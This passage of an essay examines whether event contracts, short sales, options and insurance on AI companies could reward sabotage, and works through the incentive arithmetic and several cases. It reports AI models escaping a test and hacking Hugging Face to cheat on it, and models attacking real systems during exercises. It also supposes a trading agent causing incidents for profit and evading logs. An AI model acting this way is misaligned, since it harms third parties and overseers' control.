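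Their test is harder to apply to the many contracts in between. They call a contract corruption-prone if one or more traders can "materially influence" the event, but they do not say how much influence is material. A candidate can decide an election by withdrawing, yet they would allow contracts on who wins. They see no problem with a contract on regime change in Iran, but the CFTC's proposal would treat it as involving assassination or war unless its terms excluded those causes.

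Exchanges would have to make most of these decisions, because they can certify for themselves that a new contract complies with the law. They listed more than 8,000 contracts in May 2026, compared with about 220 in all of 2021. An exchange earns fees from trading but does not bear the harm to people outside the market, so it has less reason than the public to reject a dangerous contract.

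## Short selling, sabotage and the securities of AI companies

Nobody screens bets against a company's shares the way Macey and Enriques want exchanges to screen event contracts. Once the shares trade publicly, people can bet that the price will fall, and the same fall pays them the same amount whether a recession, a fraud or a bomb caused it. A short seller who borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at $100 each and buys them back at $90 makes $10,000, minus a borrowing fee. If the price rises to $150 instead, the short seller loses $50,000. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. A $100 put that cost $3 pays $10 if the share falls to $90, and the buyer can't lose more than the $3.

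### The bombing of the Borussia Dortmund bus

The German football club Borussia Dortmund has publicly traded shares. On 11 April 2017, three bombs exploded beside the road as the team's bus left its hotel for a Champions League match. The blasts fractured the wrist of the defender Marc Bartra and damaged a police officer's hearing, according to theScore's *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence*.

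The bomber was Sergej Wenergold, a 28-year-old electrician who had borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares. Federal prosecutors counted about 15,000 options. He had bought most of them on the day of the attack, using the internet connection at the hotel where he and the team were staying. Early press reports put his stake at about €78,000. Estimates of his possible winnings varied widely, but by the time of the trial they were around half a million euros if the share price collapsed.

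Letters left near the scene blamed Islamists, but a bank reported Wenergold's unusual purchases, which led police to him. They arrested him ten days after the attack. In November 2018 a Dortmund court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). He admitted setting off the bombs but said he had meant only to spread fear and bring the share price down. The judge did not believe him and told the court, "He expected people to at least be killed" (Firstpost, 2018).

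Wenergold would have made more money from deaths than from fear alone, because a put pays more the further the price falls. The holder of a put therefore has a reason to make the event as bad as possible, while the holder of an event contract gains nothing from doing more than the terms require.

Wenergold lost nothing if the club's shares fell, so *L* was zero in the incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*. If he was sure that the attack would bring him €500,000 and thought he had a one in ten chance of getting caught, then, ignoring the cost of the bombs, the plan made financial sense unless he would have paid more than €5 million to avoid prison. If he had known he would be caught, the €500,000 would have come to about €36,000 for each year of his 14-year sentence. He matches Hanson's description of the typical saboteur quite closely, since he traded on his own account and did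 the harm himself. But buying the options from the hotel he was about to attack was a serious mistake, and a more careful trader might have been much harder to find.

### Researchers who found a weakness and shared the profits

In 2016 the security firm MedSec said it had found flaws that could let hackers interfere with pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude had an email address for such reports, but MedSec took its research to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling. SecurityWeek reported that Muddy Waters licensed the research and agreed to pay MedSec based on Muddy Waters' investment profits. Muddy Waters sold St. Jude's shares short, and the two firms published their findings on 25 August.

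They predicted that St. Jude would probably lose close to half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired the devices. The shares fell as much as 10% that day (Pressman's *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (2016)) and closed nearly 5% down (Newmarker's *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*). St. Jude sued both firms in September, accusing them of spreading false information to lower the share price (Reuters' *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016)). By then the shares had recovered most of their losses.

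University of Michigan researchers reviewed the report and said it didn't prove the flaws existed. But in January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed weaknesses in St. Jude's devices and the transmitter patients kept at home. St. Jude issued a software fix. The FDA knew of no case in which a hacker had harmed a patient.

MedSec and Muddy Waters revealed an existing weakness, and doing so caused the share price to fall, which is how a short seller profits. Publishing true information is generally lawful, so the expected penalty was small, as it is for a hedged lender who turns down an exchange offer. The arrangement paid for research that St. Jude had apparently not done well enough itself. But it also gave both firms a reason to make the flaws sound as alarming as possible and to hide them from St. Jude until the short position was in place. Patients would have been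 safer if the company had been able to prepare a fix before the public heard about the problem.

### Short sales before the attack of 7 October 2023

In December 2023, the American law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts claimed in a paper, *Trading on Terror*, that some investors had known in advance about Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October and had sold Israeli shares short. They found that short selling before the attack "exceeded the short-selling that occurred during numerous other periods of crisis", including the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels, or about $865 million, on the shares of one bank alone, Leumi.

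The profit estimate was a hundred times too high because the professors had read Israeli share prices as shekels, when they are in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel. The correct figure would be 32 million shekels, or less than $9 million. The professors reissued the paper with a correction three days later but still saw "troubling trading patterns", according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*.

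The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange also knew that an Israeli bank held the Leumi position. A senior official at the exchange thought the bank's compliance checks would probably have stopped a terrorist group from trading through it (L'Orient Today). The exchange's head of trading saw nothing in its data "even close to what they wrote in the paper" (JNS). Israel's securities regulator checked trading from before the attack for suspicious activity and found nothing that needed further investigation, according to Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023).

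Anyone who looks for odd trades before an AI incident could make a similar mistake. Thousands of securities trade every day, and some will show unusual short selling before almost any disaster. Total volumes don't show who was trading or why. In the Dortmund case, investigators could connect a named person to both the trades and the hotel. Even if the professors had been right, they would have found people who profited from knowing about an attack, which is different from attacking in order to profit.

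### Betting against AI companies

Investors have long been able to short Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but AI is only part of those companies' business. Since November 2026 they have also been able to short Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering closed on 20 November with the sale of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), for about $93.5 billion.

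Other ways to bet against the company appeared almost immediately. US exchanges listed options on 23 November (Bulusu, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*, 2026). The fund provider Leverage Shares by Themes was already advertising two funds designed to gain when Anthropic's shares fall (*How to Short Anthropic (ANT)*, 2026). Two days before Anthropic's listing, traders already held about $422 million of open positions in Anthropic-linked contracts on the cryptocurrency platforms Binance and Hyperliquid (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest*, 2026).

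On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell as much as 13%, to below the offering price. The cause was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Anyone who had bought puts the day before could have made a good profit without any AI incident. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index lost 1% one day in September after AI executives called for slower AI development.

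Investors can also buy CDS on companies that have borrowed heavily to build data centres. AI-related borrowing reached an estimated $466 billion by October 2026, up from $101 billion over the same period of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. Weekly trading in CDS on seven large technology companies rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. The table shows what protection cost in mid-October. SoftBank's figure comes from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), and the rest come from Hedgeweek.

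| Borrower | Annual cost of protecting $10 million of debt for five years |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $101,000 |
| Meta | $108,000 |
| SpaceX | $226,000 |
| Oracle | $322,000 |
| SoftBank | $424,000 |
| CoreWeave | about $1,090,000 |

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. By 25 November the annual cost of protecting $10 million of its debt had reached $1.53 million, according to Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026). In practice a buyer pays much of the cost at the start. In October the price was $1.82 million up front and $500,000 a year. If protection bought on those terms paid out after a year, when the bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer would have spent $2.32 million and would collect $6 million.

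None of these borrowers had defaulted by mid-October, according to Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026). An AI incident would have to be enormous to make Nvidia or Meta miss a debt payment. CoreWeave could default much more easily, but there are simpler ways to make that happen than causing an AI incident. A hedged lender could refuse to renegotiate CoreWeave's debt, or a fund could offer the company a cheap loan in return for a default.

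### What an AI failure is worth to a short seller

Share prices sometimes fall sharply after bad news about an AI product. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares lost nearly 8%, or about $100 billion, in the day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard was found to contain a factual error. Tesla's shares fell 5.92% on 4 September 2026, the day its Cybercab robotaxi came under investigation, according to Eastmoney's *特斯拉“赛博出租车”上路当天被查* (2026). The fall cut the company's value by about $88 billion.

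The Tesla figure probably overstates how much investors cared about the investigation. The shares had risen 5.42% the day before, when Tesla launched the production version of the car, so over the two days they lost only about 0.8%. Some of the fall may have come from traders who bought on the launch and quickly sold. But the 5.92% fall is still useful for comparing what the same stake would earn in different positions.

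Suppose someone has $50,000 and expects an incident to lower a company's share price by 5.92%, from $100 to $94.08. In the United States, a short seller generally has to deposit half the value of the shares, so $50,000 is enough to short $100,000 worth. The same money could instead buy about 16,700 one-week puts at $3 each, a plausible price for a volatile share, or a million event contracts at 5 cents each. The event contracts pay $1 each if the company reports a serious incident, for a total of $1 million, as in the first section's example.

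| Position bought with $50,000 | Profit if the incident happens and the shares fall 5.92% | Profit if the incident happens and the shares do not move |
|---|---|---|
| Short sale | $5,920 | $0 |
| Put options | about $49,000 | −$50,000 |
| Event contract | $950,000 | $950,000 |

In that example, causing the incident added $550,000 to the expected payout, against an expected cost of $250,000. If the engineer held the puts instead, the same act would add only about $54,000, which is 55% of their $99,000 payout. With the short sale, it would add about $3,000. To make the act profitable, the engineer would need around $230,000 of puts or a $3.8 million deposit for a short sale, but less than $23,000 of event contracts.

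### Whether dedicated contracts add anything

Supporters of contracts on AI incidents can argue that investors can already profit from failure on a far larger scale. A fund that wanted to profit from an accident at Anthropic could short hundreds of millions of dollars of its shares, while a new market on AI incidents might struggle to find anyone willing to risk $1 million on the other side. Investors have shorted shares and traded options for a very long time, but Hanson found very few saboteurs. If billions of dollars of bets against companies have led to so little sabotage, a small additional market seems unlikely to cause much more.

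A saboteur may also find it easier to hide a bet against a company's shares than a bet on AI incidents. Traders exchanged almost 500,000 option contracts on Anthropic by noon on 24 November. A standard option contract covers 100 shares, so $230,000 of puts at $3 per share is fewer than 800 contracts, which would hardly stand out on a day like that. Wenergold bet against a small company, and a few thousand euros of puts on a company that size attract attention. A $1 million bet in a quiet market on AI incidents would attract attention too, at least if the exchange knew who had placed it.

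This argument is convincing for wealthy outsiders but not for employees. A fund has enough money to profit from a short position, but it usually can't access a developer's safeguards and would have to recruit someone who can. An engineer may already have that access but only modest savings, which can earn far more through a contract that pays twenty times its price than through a short position.

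A narrow contract also pays on events too small to move the company's share price. An engineer holding puts would have to cause something bad enough to cut the company's value by billions of dollars, and hope that good news didn't push the price back up. For a contract on reported incidents, a minor failure that harms nobody might be enough. Such a failure is easier to arrange and to pass off as an accident, and probably carries a smaller penalty. This lowers both *c* and *qF* while leaving the payout unchanged. But a minor failure also does much less damage than the disaster a put holder would want, so dedicated contracts could lead to more sabotage with less harm each time.

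Employees often own shares in the company they work for, so they lose money if an incident lowers the share price. An employee with $1 million of shares loses $59,200 if the price falls 5.92%, which is more than the profit on $50,000 of puts. That loss would barely offset a $1 million payout from an event contract. The employee would need nearly $17 million of shares to lose that much. If the incident is too small to move the share price, owning shares does nothing to deter an employee from causing it.

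Shareholders have the strongest reason to prevent a serious incident, whichever kind of contract a saboteur holds. With Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion, a 5.92% fall in its share price would cost shareholders about $89 billion, which would justify heavy spending on access controls and monitoring. They have little financial reason to prevent incidents that don't lower the share price, even though a narrow contract could pay someone $1 million for causing one.

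## Bets on incidents at AI developers

Nobody appears to sell a $1 million contract on an AI developer's next serious incident. People already bet on AI failures, with play money on the serious ones and fairly small sums of real money on the minor ones.

### What people can bet on now

On the website Manifold, people trade in a play currency, and whoever writes a question usually decides the result. Manifold's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so a single event that killed 100 people would reach the $1 billion threshold. The harm must be "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output". In April 2025 traders put the chance of such an event at 34% by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

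In Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, traders gave a 25% chance that an AI system would cause more than $100 million of damage in 2026 by evading human oversight or acting in ways its developers did not intend. In Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, traders gave a 21% chance that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, would seriously damage a company worth over $10 billion after the company's own staff had switched it on.

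These two questions exclude sabotage because they don't count misuse by people, or agents that someone intended to cause harm. The $1 billion question does count a disaster that a person tells an AI to cause, as long as the AI does the planning. If that question paid real money, a saboteur could collect by having an AI plan and cause the disaster.

People bet real money on AI chatbot outages on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a public blockchain. One contract paid if OpenAI's ChatGPT had an outage by the end of February 2026. An incident counted only if OpenAI's status page classified it as a "Partial/Full Outage" once it was over. Contracts on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, such as *Will Claude go down 12+ times in April?*, depend on how many days a box on Anthropic's uptime page is "any color other than green". A similar contract was on whether Claude would get through March without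 any downtime.

Other contracts depend on what companies and governments decide. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it, because of a US government directive. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) paid "Yes" holders if Anthropic restored access by a given date and publicly announced it. Another Polymarket contract (2026) let people bet on whether Anthropic and the Pentagon would reach a commercial agreement by the end of April. On 10 October, traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

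| Polymarket contract (2026) | Volume | Traders | Who could decide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outage by 28 February | $99,000 | 365 | OpenAI's engineers and whoever updates its status page |
| No Claude downtime in March | $69,000 | 132 | The same people at Anthropic |
| Claude downtime on 12 or more days in April | $20,611 | 249 | The same people at Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 restored (volume by 14 June) | $53,000 | 370 | Anthropic's executives and the US government |
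| Anthropic agreement with the Pentagon by 30 April | $115,000 | 777 | Anthropic's executives and the Pentagon |

No real-money contract seems to exist yet on a security breach, a loss of control or a reported safety incident. The closest may be a contract on whether the US government will withdraw another Anthropic model in 2026. It stood at 31 cents in July on a volume of $10,400, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

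### Employees who traded on secrets

Early in 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company has not named the employee or described the trades, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events, held in 60 Polymarket accounts, going back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return. It won over $16,000 and never traded again. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting on the release date of GPT-5.2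 in December 2025.

Unusual Whales flagged these trades using signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet. Some of the traders may have been lucky or copied someone who knew more. The evidence is firmer in a case against a Google engineer. In May 2026, federal prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of trading on Google's unreleased "Year in Search" rankings. He allegedly made about $1.2 million, according to Macey and Enriques.

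These cases suggest that employees of AI companies trade on what they know. There is no sign that any of them changed a launch date or a ranking to win a bet. But some people who know a launch date can also postpone it, and an engineer who knows that a safeguard is weak may be able to switch it off. Employers therefore have to watch much the same people to prevent sabotage as to prevent insider trading.

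### What a price for each laboratory could reveal

The argument for markets on incidents at each AI laboratory is that they would inform outsiders, who know very little about what happens inside. A customer choosing between two developers, or an insurer setting their premiums, could compare the prices of contracts on each. If the chance of an incident implied by the price for one laboratory jumped from 5% to 20% overnight, a regulator would have a reason to contact it.

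Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in early 2026, so Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gauged the damage from a contract that tracked the company's expected value at its stock market listing. That value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and was back at $550 billion within a day or two.

Trading by insiders would make the prices of incident contracts more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". An engineer who feared retaliation for complaining about a fault could instead buy "Yes" contracts, which would raise the price.

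The engineer now has a financial reason not to tell the person who could fix the fault. Suppose the fault raises the chance of an incident from 5% to 20%, and the engineer spends $1,000 on 20,000 contracts at 5 cents each. Their expected payout is $4,000 if the fault stays and $1,000 if someone fixes it, a difference of $3,000. The engineer could avoid this conflict by selling as soon as the price rises. But the price may not rise far until other traders learn of the fault, and the quickest way to tell them is to publish it, much as MedSec and Muddy Waters did with St. Jude's pacemakers.

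Prices for rare events are also somewhat unreliable. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, whose study Macey and Enriques cite, examined more than 300,000 contracts on the exchange Kalshi and found that cheap contracts win substantially less often than their prices imply. Contracts on serious incidents would mostly be cheap, so their prices would probably overstate how dangerous the laboratories are. In a market with only $10,000 of trading, one enthusiastic buyer can also move the price a long way.

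Forecasting sites that don't take bets avoid the incentive problem. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) asks whether AI models that broke into another company in July 2026 also copied the files that make up an OpenAI model. The forecasters put the chance at 7%, and nobody gets paid if the answer is yes. But only 14 people had made a forecast, and an insider has little reason to join them.

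### Who could cause which failure

The incentive condition, *d*(*N* − *L*) > *c* + *qF*, gives very different results for a chatbot's blunder and a disaster. The table assumes a naked position, so *L* is zero.

| Event | Who could cause it | Probability one person can add (*d*) | Cost and legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing chatbot answer | Any user, or an AI agent working for one | High | A few hundred dollars and hardly any legal risk |
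| Service outage | Some employees, or an outside attacker | Limited, because outages are common anyway | Dismissal for an employee, and probably a criminal charge for either |
| Reportable safety incident | Employees and contractors who run tests or safeguards, or a skilled attacker | High for a few people | Little effort for some insiders, but a possible prison sentence |
| Mass-casualty disaster | Very few people | Low for almost everyone | Great effort, and life in prison |

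A chatbot gives slightly different answers each time, so a user who wants a shocking one can keep asking. If one answer in 10,000 is bad enough, 20,000 attempts have an 86% chance of producing it. At a cent per attempt this costs $200, and an AI agent could make the attempts. The plan is profitable for any payout above about $230, assuming that nobody else would have got such an answer. Sellers would soon realise this and charge nearly $1 for a contract that pays $1, so the price would no longer be useful as a forecast. The exchange could make the event harder to arrange by requiring that a newspaper report the answer or that many users receive it, though the harm to the public is small with or without such a rule.

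Outages are so frequent that a saboteur can't make one much more likely. Claude's services had incidents on 44 of the 90 days to 23 October 2026, according to APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?*. In early September, traders put the chance of a ChatGPT outage by the end of the month at 68%, so guaranteeing one would have added only 32 percentage points. A $10,000 stake at 68 cents per $1 of payout would have returned about $14,700 if an outage occurred, so sabotage would have raised the expected payout by about $4,700. An engineer who would lose a $400,000 job if caught should refuse if the chance of being caught is above 1.2%.

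Like the contract on burglaries, a contract that counts outages is riskier on its last day if one more outage would decide the payout. But an accidental outage may well happen that day anyway, which limits how much sabotage can change the odds.

Reportable safety incidents are more worrying, because several have happened by accident and a deliberate one could look like an accident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude also targeted real computer systems during a security exercise. It had been told that it had no internet access and given no limits on where it could go, so it treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What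 We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by the firm Irregular, according to Willison (2026).

Nobody has suggested that anyone staged these incidents to win a bet. But a person who prepares such tests could make a similar mistake on purpose, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent without evidence of the bet. In the first section's example, where the chance of getting caught was one in ten, causing the incident was profitable only if the contract paid more than about $455,000. That threshold falls to about $164,000 if the chance is one in fifty, and to about $73,000 if the mistake also takes no effort or expense.

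The last of those payouts may be within reach in today's AI contracts, but the first looks out of reach, since the busiest contract in the table had a total volume of $115,000. However, the Google engineer's alleged winnings show that one employee can sometimes find people willing to bet far more than that on a technology company's affairs. With a $1.2 million payout, the original plan would have an expected gain of $660,000 against an expected cost of $250,000.

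Very few people could cause a disaster that kills hundreds, and most of them would not do it for any sum. Investigators would also spend far more effort on such a case than on a broken chatbot. After an extreme enough disaster, there might be no working exchange left to pay the winner. If a contract pays only on deaths caused by an AI, the saboteur can't collect until investigators establish the AI's part in the deaths, and the same inquiry could lead to the saboteur. The motive is still possible, as Wenergold's attack on the Dortmund bus showed.

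An AI agent could also cause incidents for a trader who never asked it to. If told to make as much money as possible on prediction markets, an agent might find that causing an event is easier than predicting it. No such case seems to be publicly known, but the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test, and an agent might pursue trading profits in a similar way. The threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, and a trader who gave only a general instruction could plausibly deny any criminal intent.

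Hanson's explanation for the rarity of sabotage would also be weaker if a trader used an AI agent, because it rests partly on the risk that human accomplices might talk. An agent that runs on a developer's servers may leave logs there that could serve as evidence, but a trader who runs a freely available model on a private computer can delete its logs.

### Changing the record or keeping it empty

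Whoever updates a status page can determine how an outage contract settles without touching the service. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026), the public record of an outage on 4 February 2026, consists mostly of three short posts and a list of the affected services. It gives the times but no cause. OpenAI's page distinguishes between "Degraded performance" and an outage, and in a borderline case an employee who held "Yes" contracts could easily choose the harsher label. A colleague who noticed might take the choice for caution.

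The February contract on ChatGPT counted later revisions that upgraded an incident to an outage but didn't mention downgrades. Polymarket's September contract, *ChatGPT Outage by....?* (2026), counts revisions in both directions until the record is final. This is fairer when OpenAI corrects an honest mistake, but it also lets an employee who holds "No" contracts win by downgrading an outage. Outsiders can at least check whether a website is working. APIStatus.watch has tested Claude every five minutes since 7 September, and a contract could settle on the combined results of several such trackers.

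A safety incident may have no outside witnesses, so the developer often decides when the public hears of it. Gemini hacked the three companies in May, but Google did not confirm this until months later. A contract on whether Google would have such an incident by the end of June would have paid people who bet against one, even though it had already happened. On Manifold, the outcome of a question about stolen AI models depends on whether a laboratory announces the theft. One trader pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 breach became public only in 2024.

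Developers already have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, including their reputation and share price. A contract gives any manager who holds "No" another reason to do so. A public price for each developer could make the problem worse, because it would track reports rather than incidents. If one developer has ten incidents and reports them all, while another has twenty and reports five, the market will make the second look safer.

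Polymarket's terms partly guard against this by allowing "a consensus of credible reporting" as well as the company's own statements. Victims such as Hugging Face can disclose incidents themselves, and outside bodies can investigate. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the UK AI Security Institute published its own incident report on 4 August. But journalists and investigators have to learn of an incident first, and they may never hear of a minor one inside a developer's own network.

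Laws that require developers to report incidents would be of limited help in settling these contracts. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But it exempts those reports from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries that the state must publish from 2027 leave out the companies' names. A contract on a named developer therefore couldn't be settled using a confidential report. The officials who read the reports would also know more than the market, and some might be tempted to trade on that knowledge.

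Public databases of AI incidents have the opposite weakness, since anyone who can get a story into the news may be able to add an entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that summarises news stories automatically. It first listed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and listed it again five days later in OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). A third entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), appeared in August and also covers incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Someone counting entries would therefore count one break-in three times and could miss the other companies' cases.

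If a contract paid on the number of entries in an incident database, a trader could push the count over a threshold by persuading a few websites to cover an old incident again. The database's editors might later merge the duplicates, but perhaps not before the contract had settled. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result and others can dispute it. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* explains that the proposer, who may also hold the contract, is often responsible for knowing whether a figure is preliminary.

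### What an American exchange could list

Polymarket's page for the September outage contract sends American traders to a separate site. An exchange registered in the United States would have to satisfy the CFTC. Under its new rule, the CFTC considers whether an event within a listed activity, such as crime or terrorism, determines the payout.

A contract might pay if a named developer's model breaks into another company's computers in 2027. A person who did this on purpose would commit a federal crime. A model's accidental break-in is less clearly unlawful activity, because no human may have intended it. The exchange could avoid the question by making the contract pay if the developer *reports* a break-in. Reporting is lawful, just as a court's conviction of Bernard Madoff was, so the contract would probably not involve a listed activity. A saboteur would have nearly the same reason to cause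 the break-in under either wording.

The separate ban on contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation" fits better, because one employee might be able to cause the incident and a few executives could delay the announcement past the deadline. Macey and Enriques would presume against such a contract, as they would against one on a website outage. The safeguards they suggest might overcome the presumption, but a cap on each trader's payout would have to be well below $73,000, and an employee could get around it by trading through several friends.

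A contract on the industry-wide number of incidents in a year has a much better chance of approval, because the CFTC's reasoning about crime rates also applies to it. The description of Manifold's loss-of-control question lists 233 documented incidents for 2024, up from 149 the year before. One more incident would have raised that total by 0.4%. Insurers and companies that rely on AI might buy such a contract to hedge against a bad year.

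The exchange would still have to pay a small amount per incident instead of the full amount at a threshold. It would also have to specify in advance which database it will use, when the count closes and how it will treat duplicates. With those terms, staging a single incident would earn very little unless the saboteur held an enormous number of contracts. But no one could tell from the price which laboratory was becoming more dangerous, which was the main reason for wanting the market.

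## Liability insurance for AI developers

An insurer can inspect an AI developer before agreeing on a price, so it can more easily learn which laboratory is becoming more dangerous than traders can. Like the hedge funds that lent to RadioShack to keep it from defaulting, an insurer also gains if the event it covers never happens. In 2026, however, many insurers were trying to avoid AI risks altogether.

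### The cover on offer in 2026

Ordinary business policies already cover some AI accidents, mostly by default. Trout (2025) describes the main kinds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* General liability insurance may pay if a product containing an AI agent injures someone or damages property. Technology "errors and omissions" insurance may pay if a badly built agent gives a customer wrong information or creates a bug, and a few cyber policies may pay if an agent worsens a data breach. Hardly any of these policies mention AI, so the industry calls this cover "silent", and insurers have mostly charged nothing for it.

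More than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI-related claims, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse to pay as soon as a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

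Rosanes (2026) points out in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that policies that don't mention AI may lead to disputes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one post-mortem advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

A few specialists sell policies that cover AI explicitly. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for poor performance, false statements and regulatory violations, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. These limits are far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright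 case and that its insurance did not pay the full amount. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

Insurers have reason to withdraw from covering AI because they can't easily see how a customer uses it or whether the customer's safeguards work. They also have no typical loss on which to base a price. The cases CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

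The most serious problem is that many customers may have losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $25 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $250 million and will almost never pay more than twice that. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one defect affects them all, the average is still $250 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $25 billion and otherwise owes nothing. Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

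### Where the money goes

If an accident leaves a developer owing $200 million, its liability insurer pays all or part of that money to the people harmed. The developer at best ends up where it started, and is usually worse off because it pays part of the claim itself, loses customers and faces a higher premium the next year. Under the indemnity principle, insurance pays no more than the loss, so it gives the developer no reason to cause an accident.

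The danger of liability insurance is that an insured developer may take less care to prevent accidents. Suppose $5 million a year of extra testing would cut a developer's yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 10% to 5%. The testing is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year, but whether the developer pays for it depends on the insurance policy.

| Policy | Developer's expected saving from testing | Saving minus the $5 million cost |
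|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | +$5 million |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | −$5 million |
| Developer pays the first $60 million | $3 million | −$2 million |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the testing | $10 million | +$5 million |

Making the developer pay part of each claim helps, but here it would have to pay more than the first $100 million before testing became worthwhile. A premium discount for testing works better, provided the insurer can check that the developer does the tests. Otherwise the developer may choose safeguards that look good to an insurer but do little, a risk raised in *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*. The memo also warns that an insured developer may release riskier models or take longer to fix a fault after an incident.

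These sums leave out losses that no policy covers, such as a fall in the developer's share price, which can give it a much stronger reason for care than any deductible. Insurance is therefore most likely to make a developer careless about incidents that harm other people without lowering its share price.

### Claimants who exaggerate or stage a harm

Claimants receive the money, so they are the ones who might profit from an incident. Claimant hazard is the tendency of liability cover to attract weak, exaggerated or staged claims. The memo takes the term from a 2003 paper by Christopher Parsons. It also cites research finding that between half and two-thirds of medical malpractice claims lacked evidence of negligence, and that 42% to 50% of minor car-injury claims were unfounded or exaggerated.

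Those figures don't show that insurance caused the weak claims. Better evidence comes from companies that had to disclose what they paid to insure their directors. After they did, courts dismissed a larger share of the securities lawsuits against them, which suggests that disclosed insurance attracts weaker cases. But insurance also makes it worthwhile for people with genuine injuries to sue, so a rise in claims isn't necessarily a bad sign.

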